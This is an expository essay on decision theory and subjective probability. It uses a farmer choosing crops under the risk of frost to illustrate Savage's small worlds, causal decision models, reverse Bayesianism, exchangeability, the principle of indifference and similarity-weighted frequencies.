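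- If she prefers a bet on one event to a bet on another, she must still prefer it when both bets also win in some further case that excludes both events, and the same must hold in reverse.

These conditions hold if and only if her bets rank events by a qualitative probability. To get a unique numerical probability, Neth added Savage's requirement, applied only to bets, that one can divide the states into pieces as unlikely as one likes. The rest of the proof follows Savage in counting equally likely pieces.

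The theorem does not require expected utility, P2 or P3. It covers people who make Allais's choices and people who cannot compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star. It even covers people who choose what is worse by their own lights. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete (1998), subjects compared these lotteries:

| | Chances and prizes |
| --- | --- |
| Lottery A | 5% for $12, 5% for $14, 90% for $96 |
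| Lottery B | 10% for $12, 5% for $90, 85% for $96 |

For any given amount, lottery A gives at least as good a chance as B of winning that much or more, and for some amounts a better chance, but most subjects chose B. Machina and Schmeidler's theorem excludes these subjects because it applies only to people who prefer shifts of probability towards better prizes. Neth's theorem does not exclude them, because its requirement covers only simple bets with two prizes, and neither lottery is such a bet.

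An adviser can therefore learn the farmer's probability from simple bets and apply it to choices that confuse her. Suppose she treats a bet on frost like a bet on drawing one of 30 winning balls from 100, but can't decide between the crops. With some independent measure of her utilities, the adviser can calculate that the tender crop has the higher expected utility and recommend it to her.

The theorem still doesn't cover everyone. People who enjoy gambling may prefer a bet to getting its better prize for certain, and those who make Ellsberg's choices violate the condition about adding a further way to win. The theorem also excludes anyone who has no opinion about which of two events is more likely. The requirement of ever smaller pieces can still be met only if there are infinitely many states. Neth saw this requirement, and the requirement that the decision maker prefer something to something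 else, as conditions for measuring beliefs rather than for having them. Neth found it most natural to treat comparisons of likelihood as real mental states and the numbers as a way to represent them. On this view, the monk may think frost is unlikely even though nobody can learn this from his preferences.

The farmer whose coins double in value after a frost satisfies all of Neth's conditions, and the unique probability of frost derived from her bets is still 6/13. An observer relying on her bets would also misjudge which events she thinks more likely. She thinks frost is less likely than drawing one of 40 winning balls from 100, but with coins as prizes she would rather bet on frost, because that bet is worth 0.6 to her and the bet on the balls is worth 0.52. Neth's theorem removes the need to assume that she is rational in all her choices, but an observer who wants to infer her beliefs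 still has to know that the prize is worth the same to her in any weather.

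## From a mental model to states, acts and outcomes

Savage's theorem and its successors start from a finished list of states, which the newcomer to the valley doesn't have. She knows that cold air settles on clear, still nights, and she has to work out which kinds of spring to distinguish and what each crop would yield in each.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and he showed how to fix a list of states that is too short. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and he must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. If he doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, he needs four states instead of two, because each state must specify both whether the sixth egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the rest. Likewise, if the farmer is unsure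 whether frost kills the tender crop, she can divide "frost" into "frost, which would kill it" and "frost, which would not". Savage dealt with chains of decisions by treating a whole plan as one act, so planting the tender crop and sowing again if it dies would count as a single act.

Taken to the limit, these repairs leave a person with only one decision, which is how to live her whole life given everything that might happen. Savage called that task "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead make decisions using small worlds, which are simplified versions of this grand world. A small world neglects some distinctions, so each of its states is a set of grand-world states. Its outcomes are simplified too. Savage's character Jones chooses between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars as if he knew exactly what each was worth to him. But the convertible's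 value depends on whether he gets his long vacation in a warm place, and the money's value depends on whether someone in his family falls ill. An outcome in the small world is therefore an act in the grand world, with uncertain results. Savage doubted that anyone could come close to describing a final outcome.

A simplified problem may therefore give a different answer from the full one, and Savage worked out how. Suppose that a small world satisfies all seven of his postulates, and that it contains two outcomes, g and h, of which h is better. The probability that the person's small-world preferences imply for an event B is

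Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) ÷ E(h − g),

where P is her grand-world probability, E(h − g) is the expected advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is that advantage given B. Q agrees with P only if h has the same expected advantage over g in every event. Savage called a small world a *microcosm* if its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world, and a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies the postulates but may fail to match.

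The two differ for the farmer whose coins are worth twice as much after a frost. Let g be no coin and h one coin. Her grand-world probability of frost is 0.3, so Q(frost) = 0.3 × 2 ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 6/13, or about 0.46. This figure misled the observer of her bets, and now it can mislead the farmer too. If her small world contains only weather, coins and enough coin tosses to satisfy P6, her preferences obey every postulate, and she has no sign that anything is wrong until she adds the price of food.

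Savage thought that one could usually enlarge a small world until it satisfied the postulates. He had no general criterion for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore gave another reason for staying within small worlds. He pointed out that Savage's postulates require only that a person's judgments fit together. She gets them to fit by making snap judgments, checking them against one another and revising them, much as Savage revised his answers to Allais. To finish, she must consider in advance everything she might learn and what she would then believe. That is possible in a game with known rules but hopeless in science, where nobody can guess what possibilities later generations will take seriously.

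### Acts that the farmer's model rules out

Even with only two states, Savage's framework requires the farmer to rank acts that her own model excludes. Her two states and three outcomes give nine acts, and three of them yield a full tender harvest after a frost, although in her model frost kills the tender crop. One of the three is the constant act that yields a full tender harvest in any weather. Savage's theory needs that act in particular, because it defines her preference between two outcomes as her preference between the constant acts that yield them.

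*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on rival frameworks, gives a more extreme example, an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. The mathematician Ethan Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they feel cannot happen.

One could try to make the farmer's impossible act possible by supposing that a rich uncle promises to give her, if there is a frost, as much grain as a full tender harvest would sell for. But the outcome is then a gift of grain, which may be worth more to her in a year when frost has made food scarce. Her model excludes most of Savage's acts if she describes outcomes in detail, but if she describes them loosely, an outcome may be worth more in one state than in another, and the derived probability may be wrong. Bolker's objection therefore cannot be dismissed as a complaint about far-fetched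 examples.

### Causal equations in place of a table

In *Subjective Causality* (2024), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Evan Piermont start from something much closer to the farmer's mental model, a causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. Such a model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of its *exogenous* variables, and a *context* is one complete setting of these variables. Each of the other variables, called *endogenous*, has an equation that determines its value from other variables. No variable may depend on itself, either directly or through other variables.

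To keep the farmer's model small, suppose that only one night matters. The sky may be clear or cloudy and the wind still or blowing, which makes four contexts. The endogenous variables are the crop, the heaters, frost on the field and the harvest:

- Crop = tender. (The seed is already in the drill, so this is what she will plant unless she intervenes.)
- Heaters = off.
- Frost = yes if the sky is clear, the wind is still and the heaters are off; otherwise no.
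- Harvest = 60 if the crop is hardy. If it is tender, harvest = 100 without frost and 0 with frost.

An action is an *intervention*, which sets one or more endogenous variables to chosen values by replacing their equations and leaving the other equations unchanged. Lighting the heaters replaces "heaters = off" with "heaters = on", and the equations for frost and harvest then give the consequences. She can't intervene on the sky or the wind, but she can make her action depend on them, as in "if the sky is clear and the wind is still, light the heaters".

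We use the equations to turn this conditional action into a Savage act, one context at a time. On the clear, still night, solving the equations as they stand gives a tender crop, heaters off, a frost and a harvest of 0. The condition holds, so the action is to light the heaters. We then replace the equation for the heaters and solve again, which gives a tender crop, heaters on, no frost and a harvest of 100. The outcome is this second solution, with the values of all the variables, including the sky and the wind. Repeating these steps for the other three contexts gives an outcome for every context, which completes the Savage act.

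If the fuel for the heaters costs her 10, her utilities are as follows.

| | Clear and still | Any other night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant the hardy crop | 60 | 60 |
| Plant the tender crop, heaters off | 0 | 100 |
| Plant the tender crop, heaters on | 90 | 90 |
| Plant the tender crop, heaters on only if clear and still | 90 | 100 |

If the probability of a clear, still night is 0.3, the expected utilities are 60, 70, 90 and 97. Frost on the field can't serve as a state once she has heaters, so here it is a variable with an equation, and the states describe the weather that causes it.

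### What her preferences reveal about the equations

Halpern and Piermont's theorem goes in the opposite direction, from preferences to a model. An observer can find out what the farmer thinks heaters do by asking whether a further intervention would matter to her. Suppose the night is clear and still and the tender crop is in the ground. She compares lighting the heaters with lighting them and also having a miracle keep off the frost. If she thinks the heaters work, she is indifferent, because the miracle adds nothing. If she thinks they are useless, she prefers to have the miracle as well.

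The theorem has five axioms:

- Cancellation is a condition like those of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. It excludes sets of preferences that no weights on the states could fit.
- Model uniqueness means that she is certain of the equations and uncertain only about the context.
- Definiteness means that after any intervention, each remaining variable has some value at which fixing it would make no difference to her.
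- Centeredness means that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Recursivity means that no variable influences itself through a chain of others.

Her preferences among all actions satisfy these axioms if and only if she ranks actions by expected utility under some causal model, some probability on contexts and some utility on outcomes. The model has only finitely many contexts, so she doesn't need opinions about an infinite sequence of coin tosses.

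The theorem does not always determine the equations. If the farmer doesn't mind frost on her field when it is planted with the hardy crop, her preferences don't show whether she expects frost there. Her choices then also fit a bizarre model in which frost strikes only fields planted with the tender crop. Halpern and Piermont proved that the equations are unique, for every context that affects her preferences, exactly when she satisfies a stronger version of definiteness, which requires that there be only one value at which fixing a variable would make no difference. Few people meet this requirement, because they would have to care at least slightly about every variable, however the others were set.

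Halpern and Piermont did not claim that the probability or the utility is unique. Their outcomes include the context, so no outcome of a clear, still night can also occur on a cloudy one, and one can rescale the utilities in the two contexts separately. For example, if the farmer's utilities for a clear, still night are halved and its probability is raised from 0.3 to 6/13, the expected utility of every action is divided by 1.3, so the ranking stays the same. One can infer from her preferences what she thinks heaters do to frost, but not how likely she thinks a clear, still night is.

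The framework also still requires hypothetical actions. The farmer must rank interventions on every endogenous variable, including one that sets the harvest to 100 after a hard frost. She can at least tell what this intervention means: the equation for the harvest no longer applies, but the others do. The theory does not need constant acts, since no outcome can occur in two contexts.

The decision maker must be certain of her equations, but this is less of a limitation than it seems. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) gives a causal version of Savage's theorem in which she can spread her belief over several causal models. If the farmer believes to degree 0.8 that her heaters work, lighting them on a clear, still night is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and her best plan is worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91.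 She could get the same result from a single model by adding "whether the heaters work" to the context, as Savage did with the effect of a rotten egg.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by giving up the division into states, acts and outcomes. In the theory that he and Bolker developed in the 1960s, a person ranks propositions according to how much she would like them to be true. "There is a frost" is a proposition, and so is "I plant the tender crop". Each has a probability and a *desirability*. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is a weighted average of theirs:

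U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] ÷ [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose the farmer gives a probability of 0.5 to planting the tender crop, and a probability of 0.3 to frost whichever crop she plants. Then "tender crop and frost" has probability 0.15 and desirability 0, and "tender crop and no frost" has probability 0.35 and desirability 100. Planting the tender crop has a desirability of (0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 100) ÷ 0.5 = 70, as before. She never has to consider a full harvest of the tender crop after a frost, because the theory leaves out propositions she thinks cannot be true.

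Jeffrey thought the theory's main virtue was that it does without gambles and every other idea that involves causation. This is also a difficulty for a farmer with heaters. If she usually lights them on nights when frost is likely, "the heaters are off" is good news about the weather and may be more desirable than "the heaters are on", even though switching them off does not prevent frost. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that the framework does not force her to choose the more desirable proposition. She can combine the framework with a causal rule, but then she needs something like Halpern and Piermont's equations.

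The theory also determines her probabilities less precisely than Savage's does, because preferences among propositions usually fit more than one probability. For example, multiplying the probability of each of the farmer's four possibilities by (100 + U)/165, where U is its desirability, and replacing U with 200U/(100 + U) leaves the preferences unchanged.

| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
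| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tender crop, frost | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Tender crop, no frost | 0.35 | 100 | 0.42 | 100 |
| Hardy crop, frost | 0.15 | 60 | 0.15 | 75 |
| Hardy crop, no frost | 0.35 | 60 | 0.34 | 75 |

The tender crop now has a desirability of about 82 and the hardy crop 75. Her ranking of all the propositions built from these four is unchanged, but the probability of frost has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.24.

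The discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two ways to restore uniqueness. One is to assume that desirability has no limits. In the example, the factor (100 + U)/165 would become negative for a disaster worse than −100, and if desirability is unlimited in both directions, every such rescaling produces a negative factor somewhere. The other is to take comparisons of likelihood as given, alongside preferences. The second is more believable for the farmer, since she can say that frost seems less likely than not but has no need to consider unlimited disasters.

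### Building states from descriptions

Savage assumed that the decision maker constructs the states while thinking about her problem, but his theory begins after she has finished. Blume, Easley and Halpern tried to include this construction in the theory in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). They started with choices described as simple programs, such as "if the sky is clear, then plant the hardy crop, else plant the tender crop". The farmer has a finite list of yes-or-no questions about the world, called tests, and a finite list of basic choices, which she can combine with "if", "then" and "else". If her preferences among these programs satisfy certain axioms, above all cancellation, there are states, outcomes, a probability and a utility that represent her as maximizing expected utility, so an observer doesn't have to supply the states or outcomes.

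A *theory* represents her mental model as a set of statements that she takes to be true in every state. Three yes-or-no tests, on whether the sky is clear, the wind is still and there is a frost, have eight combinations of answers. If her theory includes the statement that there is a frost exactly when the sky is clear and the wind is still, only four combinations remain.

Since programs are pieces of text, the decision maker may treat two descriptions of the same event differently. Blume and colleagues applied this to a 1982 study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients in 100 were still alive after treatment, after one year and after five years. Others read how many had died by the same points. The figures were equivalent, but 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second. In Savage's framework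 both groups faced the same acts, so the wording could not matter. Blume and colleagues treat "68 are alive" and "32 have died" as separate tests unless a person's theory connects them.

This account of how a mental model produces states is more realistic, but someone still has to choose the list of tests first. A farmer with no word for hail can't construct a state that contains it.

### Models that are too coarse

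A person's model may also lack distinctions that an observer makes. In *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating* (2016), the economists Stefania Minardi and Andrei Savochkin showed how an observer might detect this. In their example, a firm will pay its shareholders a dividend at the end of the year and then close. The dividend is $4 if demand is strong and the firm expands, $2 if demand is strong and the firm does not expand, and $1 if demand is weak. A low profit at mid-year means either that demand is weak or that the firm is spending money on expansion.

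At the start of the year, an investor will pay something for an option that is worth having only if the dividend exceeds $3. After a report of low profit, she will pay no more than $1 for a share. No probability fits both choices. The option is worth something to her only if she gives the $4 dividend some chance, but then the share would be worth more than $1 to her after the report, because low profit is what an expanding firm would report.

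Minardi and Savochkin attribute this to her thinking in coarser contingencies than the observer's states. Suppose she distinguishes only strong and weak demand. Within "strong demand", the $4 dividend has a weight of 0.4 and the $2 dividend 0.6. When news arrives, she keeps a contingency if the news is consistent with at least half of its weight, and otherwise drops it. Low profit is consistent with only 0.4 of "strong demand", so she drops it and values the share at $1. High profit is consistent with 0.6, so she keeps the whole contingency. If she values money by its amount, she then prices the share at 0.4 × $4 + 0.6 × $2 = $2.80, although the firm can now pay only $2. Minardi and Savochkin called the first mistake an exclusion error and the second an inclusion error.

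Savage's small worlds are also coarse, but their events consist of whole small-world states. The investor goes wrong because the profit report splits one of her contingencies in two. Her coarse view is unrelated to surprise, since in this theory she never learns a new distinction from news.

### Discovering hail

A small world groups states together without leaving any out. Savage allowed people to ignore a state altogether if they considered it virtually impossible. A farmer who has never heard of hail has made no such judgment, and when she hears of it she has to add a state to her list. Ordinary updating on evidence can't add one, because it only removes states.

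The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case. According to Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, becoming aware of something new should not change the relative probabilities of the events she already knew about. For any two such events E and F that had a positive probability,

new P(E) ÷ new P(F) = old P(E) ÷ old P(F).

Suppose the farmer gave frost a probability of 0.3 and no frost 0.7. She then discovers hail, which she had not included in either case, and gives it 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 in the old proportions, so frost gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and a spring with neither gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If she later learned that hail never reaches her valley, ordinary updating would divide both numbers by 0.9 and restore the original 0.3 and 0.7. The rule gets its name from this reversal.

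Karni and Vierø derived the rule from preferences. Under one of their axioms, her ranking of lotteries with known chances does not depend on which acts she is aware of. Together with the other axioms, this implies that she does not change her mind about the old possibilities merely because she has thought of a new one. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* extends the result to people who do not maximize expected utility, so it can cover those who make Allais's choices. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies it to someone who draws objects one at a time and comes across a kind she has never seen.

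The rule does not determine the new state's probability. Suppose that hail destroys the tender crop and spares the hardy one, which is worth 60. If the probability of hail is 0.1, the tender crop is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, and she should plant it. If the probability is 0.15, the tender crop is worth 0.85 × 70 = 59.5, and she should plant the hardy crop. The better choice changes at 1/7, and she needs evidence about hail to judge whether its probability is above or below that. Extensions of the rule restrict the probability only slightly. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) requires only that the old states together keep positive probability, and *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) requires only that at least some of the newly discovered possibilities receive positive probability.

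Her answer also depends on what she meant by "no frost". *Unforeseen Evidence* distinguishes *expansion*, in which a new state joins the list, from *refinement*, in which an old state divides into several. If "no frost" meant any spring without frost, it already included springs with hail, though she had never thought of them. When she discovers hail, she then divides the old 0.7 into 0.1 for hail and 0.6 for a spring with neither, while frost stays at 0.3. The tender crop is now worth 60, the same as the hardy crop, whereas under expansion it was worth 63. The rule permits both results. Her earlier choices may not show which meaning she had in mind, because she had never considered a case in which it mattered.

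One can also doubt that the old proportions should survive. Suppose she hears about hail from a neighbour who explains that this valley gets warm, stormy springs. The explanation is ordinary evidence that frost is less likely, and she could separate it from the discovery of hail. Binmore's doubt is more fundamental. A person with limited time examines likely events closely and remote ones hardly at all. When a remote event becomes important, she has good reason to think everything through again, and she may reverse her view of which of two old events is more likely. Reverse Bayesianism rules out such a reversal, so it is better suited to a farmer who had thought carefully about frost before she heard of hail than to one who had not.

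The rule is harder to apply when someone else reveals new possibilities on purpose. For example, a merchant who tells the farmer about hail may want to sell her nets. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* notes that spreading belief over all the newly discovered possibilities could then conflict with the other person's reasons for revealing them. It therefore keeps the old proportions only among the possibilities that the decision maker cannot rule out after considering those reasons.

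A farmer who has been surprised once may expect to be surprised again. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who anticipate discoveries they cannot yet describe. Such a person has a belief about how likely she is to meet an unknown outcome, and she assigns that outcome a utility even though it may not exist. Suppose that the farmer, before hearing of hail, gives probability 0.1 to "something I haven't thought of". The known possibilities then contribute 63 to the value of the tender crop and 54 to that of the hardy crop. She should plant the tender crop unless she expects the hardy crop to be better by more than 90 if the unknown event happens.

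## Getting numbers from frequencies, symmetry and similar cases

A farmer who has listed the possibilities for spring as frost, hail or neither still has to decide how likely each one is. The consistency axioms barely constrain her answer, since they allow a probability of 0.95 for frost as well as 0.05. If one of these numbers is better founded, the reason must lie outside her preferences.

Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, calls a decision objectively rational for someone if others could convince her that it is right, and subjectively rational if they could not convince her that it is wrong. For a person who only wants a long life, avoiding cigarettes is objectively rational because the evidence would convince her. The evidence on mobile phones was inconclusive when Gilboa wrote, so using one and avoiding one were both subjectively rational for her. By the same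 test, the farmer's number is well founded if she could persuade a doubtful neighbour to accept it, for example by showing him past records, pointing to a symmetry, or describing earlier springs that resembled this one.

### Twelve frosts in forty springs

Suppose the farmer finds a notebook in which the previous owner recorded 12 frosts in 40 springs. That is a frequency of 0.3 for past springs, but she wants a probability for next spring. De Finetti connected the two through *exchangeability*. A sequence of springs is exchangeable for her if the probability she gives to any pattern of frosts depends only on how many frosts it contains. For example, she would consider "frost, none, none" as likely as "none, frost, none" or "none, none, frost".

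Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than treating the springs as independent with a known chance of frost. If she did that, she could learn nothing about the next spring from the notebook. With exchangeability, a record with many frosts can make another frost seem more likely.

De Finetti's representation theorem says what such beliefs must look like. If an unending sequence of springs is exchangeable for her, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that, for any n and k, her probability for a particular pattern with k frosts in n springs is

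∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of that pattern if every spring independently has a chance θ of frost. So she has the same beliefs about frost as someone who thinks the valley has a fixed but unknown chance of frost and assigns probabilities to its possible values. She need not believe that such a chance exists, because she can interpret θ as the long-run frequency of frost.

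The theorem leaves μ open. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had earlier treated every value of θ as equally likely at the start, which is also how Gilboa's textbook Bayesian treats a coin of unknown bias. After k frosts in n springs, the probability of a frost in the next one is then

∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ ÷ ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For 12 frosts in 40 springs it gives 13/42, or about 0.31. The tender crop is then worth about 69 and the hardy crop 60, so she should plant the tender crop.

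Other starting opinions give different probabilities. One farmer might start with an opinion equivalent to having seen ten earlier springs, nine of them with frost, which makes her probability (k + 9)/(n + 10). Another might be certain that θ is 0.9.

| Starting opinion | No records | 12 frosts in 40 springs | 120 frosts in 400 springs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every θ equally likely | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
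| As if from nine frosts in ten springs | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Certain that θ is 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first two farmers still plant different crops after 40 springs, but after 400 they agree, and their starting opinions hardly matter. The third farmer never learns anything. Gilboa imagined being tried by a jury that took its prior from his mother. She would put the probability of his guilt at zero, so no evidence could raise it.

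Exchangeability is itself an opinion, and the notebook records can be a reason to doubt it. Suppose all 12 frosts fell in the first 20 springs. A farmer who insists on exchangeability ignores the order and still says 13/42. One who thinks the valley has changed might use only the last 20 springs, for which Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or about 0.05. Her mental model is useful here, although it contains no numbers. If cold air used to collect behind a hedge and the owner then cut the hedge down, she can learn little from the early springs about the field as it is now. The springs are also not exchangeable if a frost in one year changes the chance of frost in the next.

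Gaps in the records cause a different difficulty. Arad and Gayer (2010), in *Imprecise Datasets as a Source for Ambiguity*, described a patient who knows that a treatment worked in 30 of 50 past cases, then hears that the hospital has lost 20 further records. The success rate could now be anything from 30/70 to 50/70. If damp had destroyed ten more pages of the farmer's notebook, the frequency of frost could be anything from 12/50 to 22/50 (0.24 to 0.44), and her choice of crop depends on whether the chance is above 0.4. She can ignore the lost pages if the damp destroyed them at random, but not if the owner tended to neglect his notebook in years when frost had ruined him. In Arad and Gayer's experiment, the beliefs of people who saw precise records added up as probabilities should, but those of people who saw imprecise records did not.

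### Symmetry from knowledge and symmetry from ignorance

Before the farmer finds the notebook, Laplace's rule gives her a probability of ½ for frost. This number comes from treating all values of θ alike, not from any evidence. Treating them alike applies the *principle of indifference*. Under this principle, if exactly one of n possibilities must happen and you have no reason to think any of them more likely than another, each gets a probability of 1/n.

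The result depends on how she describes the possibilities. If her list is "frost" and "no frost", frost gets probability ½. If it is "frost", "no frost and a wet spring" and "no frost and a dry spring", frost gets ⅓. She would plant the hardy crop if she used the first list and the tender crop if she used the second, though she knows the same things about frost in both cases.

The problem remains if she applies the principle to the chance of frost instead of to frost itself. If θ is the chance of frost in one spring, θ² is the chance of frost in both of two given springs. She is just as ignorant of θ² as of θ, but if she treats all values of θ² as equally likely, her probability of frost next spring is ⅔ instead of ½. With the forty springs recorded in her notebook, the same change only moves her probability from 0.31 to 14/43, or about 0.33. Her choice of description therefore matters little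 after forty springs of evidence, although it fully determines her probability when she has none.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, used an example of Schmeidler's to separate two reasons for assigning a probability of ½. You have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger has a coin you know nothing about. You give heads ½ for both coins, for yours because of the record and for the stranger's because you have no reason to favour either side. The two judgments feel different, and the three authors objected that a single probability cannot express the difference.

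That is true of a bet on one toss, but a Bayesian can express the difference between the coins in what she expects to learn from further tosses. Suppose each coin now comes up heads ten times in a row. If she started with Laplace's uniform distribution for both, her probability of heads on the next toss rises to 511/1,012, or about 0.505, for her own coin and to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the stranger's. The spread of her belief over θ reflects how much evidence she has. But she had no evidence for the uniform distribution either, so that part of the objection remains. Gilboa and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply and pointed out that adding the amount of evidence to the description of the states only moves the problem to the prior on the larger set of states.

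They found the principle of indifference convincing in only two kinds of case. In one, a physical mechanism is symmetrical, as with the two sides of a coin. In the other, the possibilities form an ever finer pattern, as on a roulette wheel with many narrow slots, alternately red and black. An argument that goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré applies to the wheel. As long as your belief about how far the wheel will turn varies smoothly, each red slot is about as likely as the black slot next to it, so red as a whole has a probability of about ½.

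Frost fits neither case, because nothing about a valley makes cold and mild springs symmetric, and they do not alternate in narrow bands. Gilboa and colleagues imagined asking a Martian for the probability of a war on Earth. They argued that his knowing nothing about wars would not justify an answer of 50%. In Gilboa's own example, someone sees a campus notice for a talk called "Arbodytes and Cyclophines" and, having never met either word, has to say how probable it is that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines. If ignorance justifies ½, it also seems to justify ½ for the claim that all Cyclophines are Arbodytes and for the claim that nothing is both.

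### Weighing similar cases

Past springs differ, so the farmer may not want to count them all equally. If the coming spring follows a dry winter, she could count only springs that followed dry winters, or only those in which the stream was also low, and each choice would give a different frequency. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Naive Probability*, used Hillary Clinton's chances of winning the 2016 election to illustrate this problem. One could compare her with women, Democrats or Yale graduates who had sought the presidency, and no single group is the right one. As the farmer requires past springs to match the coming one more closely, she has fewer to count, and eventually she has none.

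Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, proposed a way to keep all the cases and give the closer ones more weight. Their example is a doctor whose past patients differ from the new one in age and in the state of their hearts. Let s(j) be how similar past case j is to the present one. The probability of an outcome is then

(sum of s(j) over the past cases with that outcome) ÷ (sum of s(j) over all past cases).

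Suppose that the farmer remembers three springs. One had a frost and resembled the coming spring closely, with a similarity of 0.9. The other two had no frost and have similarities of 0.6 and 0.5. Her probability of frost is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.45,

so she should plant the hardy crop. Counting the three springs equally would have given ⅓ and favoured the tender crop. Equal similarities always turn the formula into an ordinary frequency. A similarity of 1 for identical cases and 0 for all others turns it into the frequency among identical cases, so the formula covers everything between these extremes.

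Billot and colleagues derived it from conditions on how a person's beliefs depend on her database of cases. One condition is that the order of the cases does not matter. This resembles exchangeability but is less restrictive, because the date of a case can be part of its description and so affect its similarity. The main condition, the *concatenation axiom*, is that the belief a person forms from two databases together must lie between the beliefs she would form from each alone. If one neighbour's records would lead the farmer to a probability of 0.2 and another's to 0.35, the two together must lead her to a probability in between. So if each set of records alone would make her plant the tender crop, the two together must also do so.

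The two conditions imply that her belief is a weighted average of the beliefs each case would produce alone, with weights that are unique up to a common factor. Two more assumptions turn this into the formula above: an outcome that has never occurred gets probability 0, and renaming the outcomes changes nothing else. The theorem also requires beliefs that do not all lie on one line, so there must be at least three possible outcomes. With only frost and no frost, every belief is a point on the line from 0 to 1. Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and Schmeidler dealt with the two-outcome problem separately. Wang (2019), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, later extended the theorem to situations where different cases lead to the same belief.

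Billot and colleagues acknowledged that the formula is unreasonable for very small databases. After a single spring with a frost, it gives frost a probability of 1, while Laplace's rule gives ⅔. It also gives hail a probability of 0 until hail has fallen, so it doesn't help a farmer who has just learned that hail exists.

The concatenation axiom is questionable for small databases too. Suppose two neighbours each remember a different spring, and both springs had a frost. Laplace's rule gives frost a probability of ⅔ on either memory alone and ¾ on both. The axiom requires the combined probability to lie between the two separate ones, so it must stay at ⅔. Yet two frosts seem better evidence than one. When each database has hundreds of cases, the disagreement almost vanishes, and Billot and colleagues intended the formula for databases that are large, but not so large that they always contain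 enough identical cases.

The axiom can fail for large databases as well if the person uses them to estimate a quantity and then calculates her probabilities from it. Suppose one record of a coin's tosses contains only heads and another, equally long, contains only tails. From the first record alone she would predict that the next two tosses will both land heads, and from the second alone that both will land tails. From the two records together she would estimate the chance of heads at ½ and so give "heads, then tails" a probability of ¼. Both original predictions give that sequence a probability of 0, so any average of them does too.

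The formula also requires numbers for similarity, which Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008) argue in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling* can be estimated from data. Without such estimates, the farmer might only be exchanging one unsupported number for several. Their example is an admissions officer, Ann, who wants to know the probability that an applicant will complete a doctorate. She considers a family of similarity functions, which might differ in how much weight they put on examination marks. For each function, she predicts every past student's result from the results of all the others. She then adopts the function whose predictions have the smallest sum of squared errors. The farmer could do the same with 40 springs, though not with three, using her mental model to choose which features to compare.

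The method works for Ann because one student's success hardly affects another's. The same paper contrasts her with Bob, who is thinking of joining the army and wants to know the probability of a war. Two recent wars in the same region might make a third more or less likely, depending on how each influenced the next. Weighting the wars by similarity leaves out this influence, which matters most. Gilboa and colleagues concluded that Bob may have no reasoned way to arrive at a single probability. *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies* adapts the approach to people in a position like his by deriving a set of probabilities from past cases instead of a single one.

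### Counting mental models

The methods above are ways someone could arrive at a number. In 1999, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and four colleagues proposed a theory of how people who have never studied probability actually do it. Their "mental model" is narrower than the farmer's whole understanding of her valley. Johnson-Laird and Savary explained in *Illusory Inferences about Probabilities* (1996) that a person who hears a description imagines the situations that would make it true, and that each of her models represents one set of such situations.

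According to the theory, people treat each model as equally likely unless they believe otherwise. They take the probability of an event to be the proportion of models in which it occurs. Suppose that someone tells the farmer only that there will be frost or hail this spring, or both. She forms three models:

- frost without hail;
- hail without frost;
- frost and hail.

Frost occurs in two of the three models, so she gives it a probability of ⅔, and she gives "frost and hail" ⅓. She applies the principle of indifference out of habit, treating the models as equally likely. If she already believes that hail is rare, she gives the models with hail less weight.

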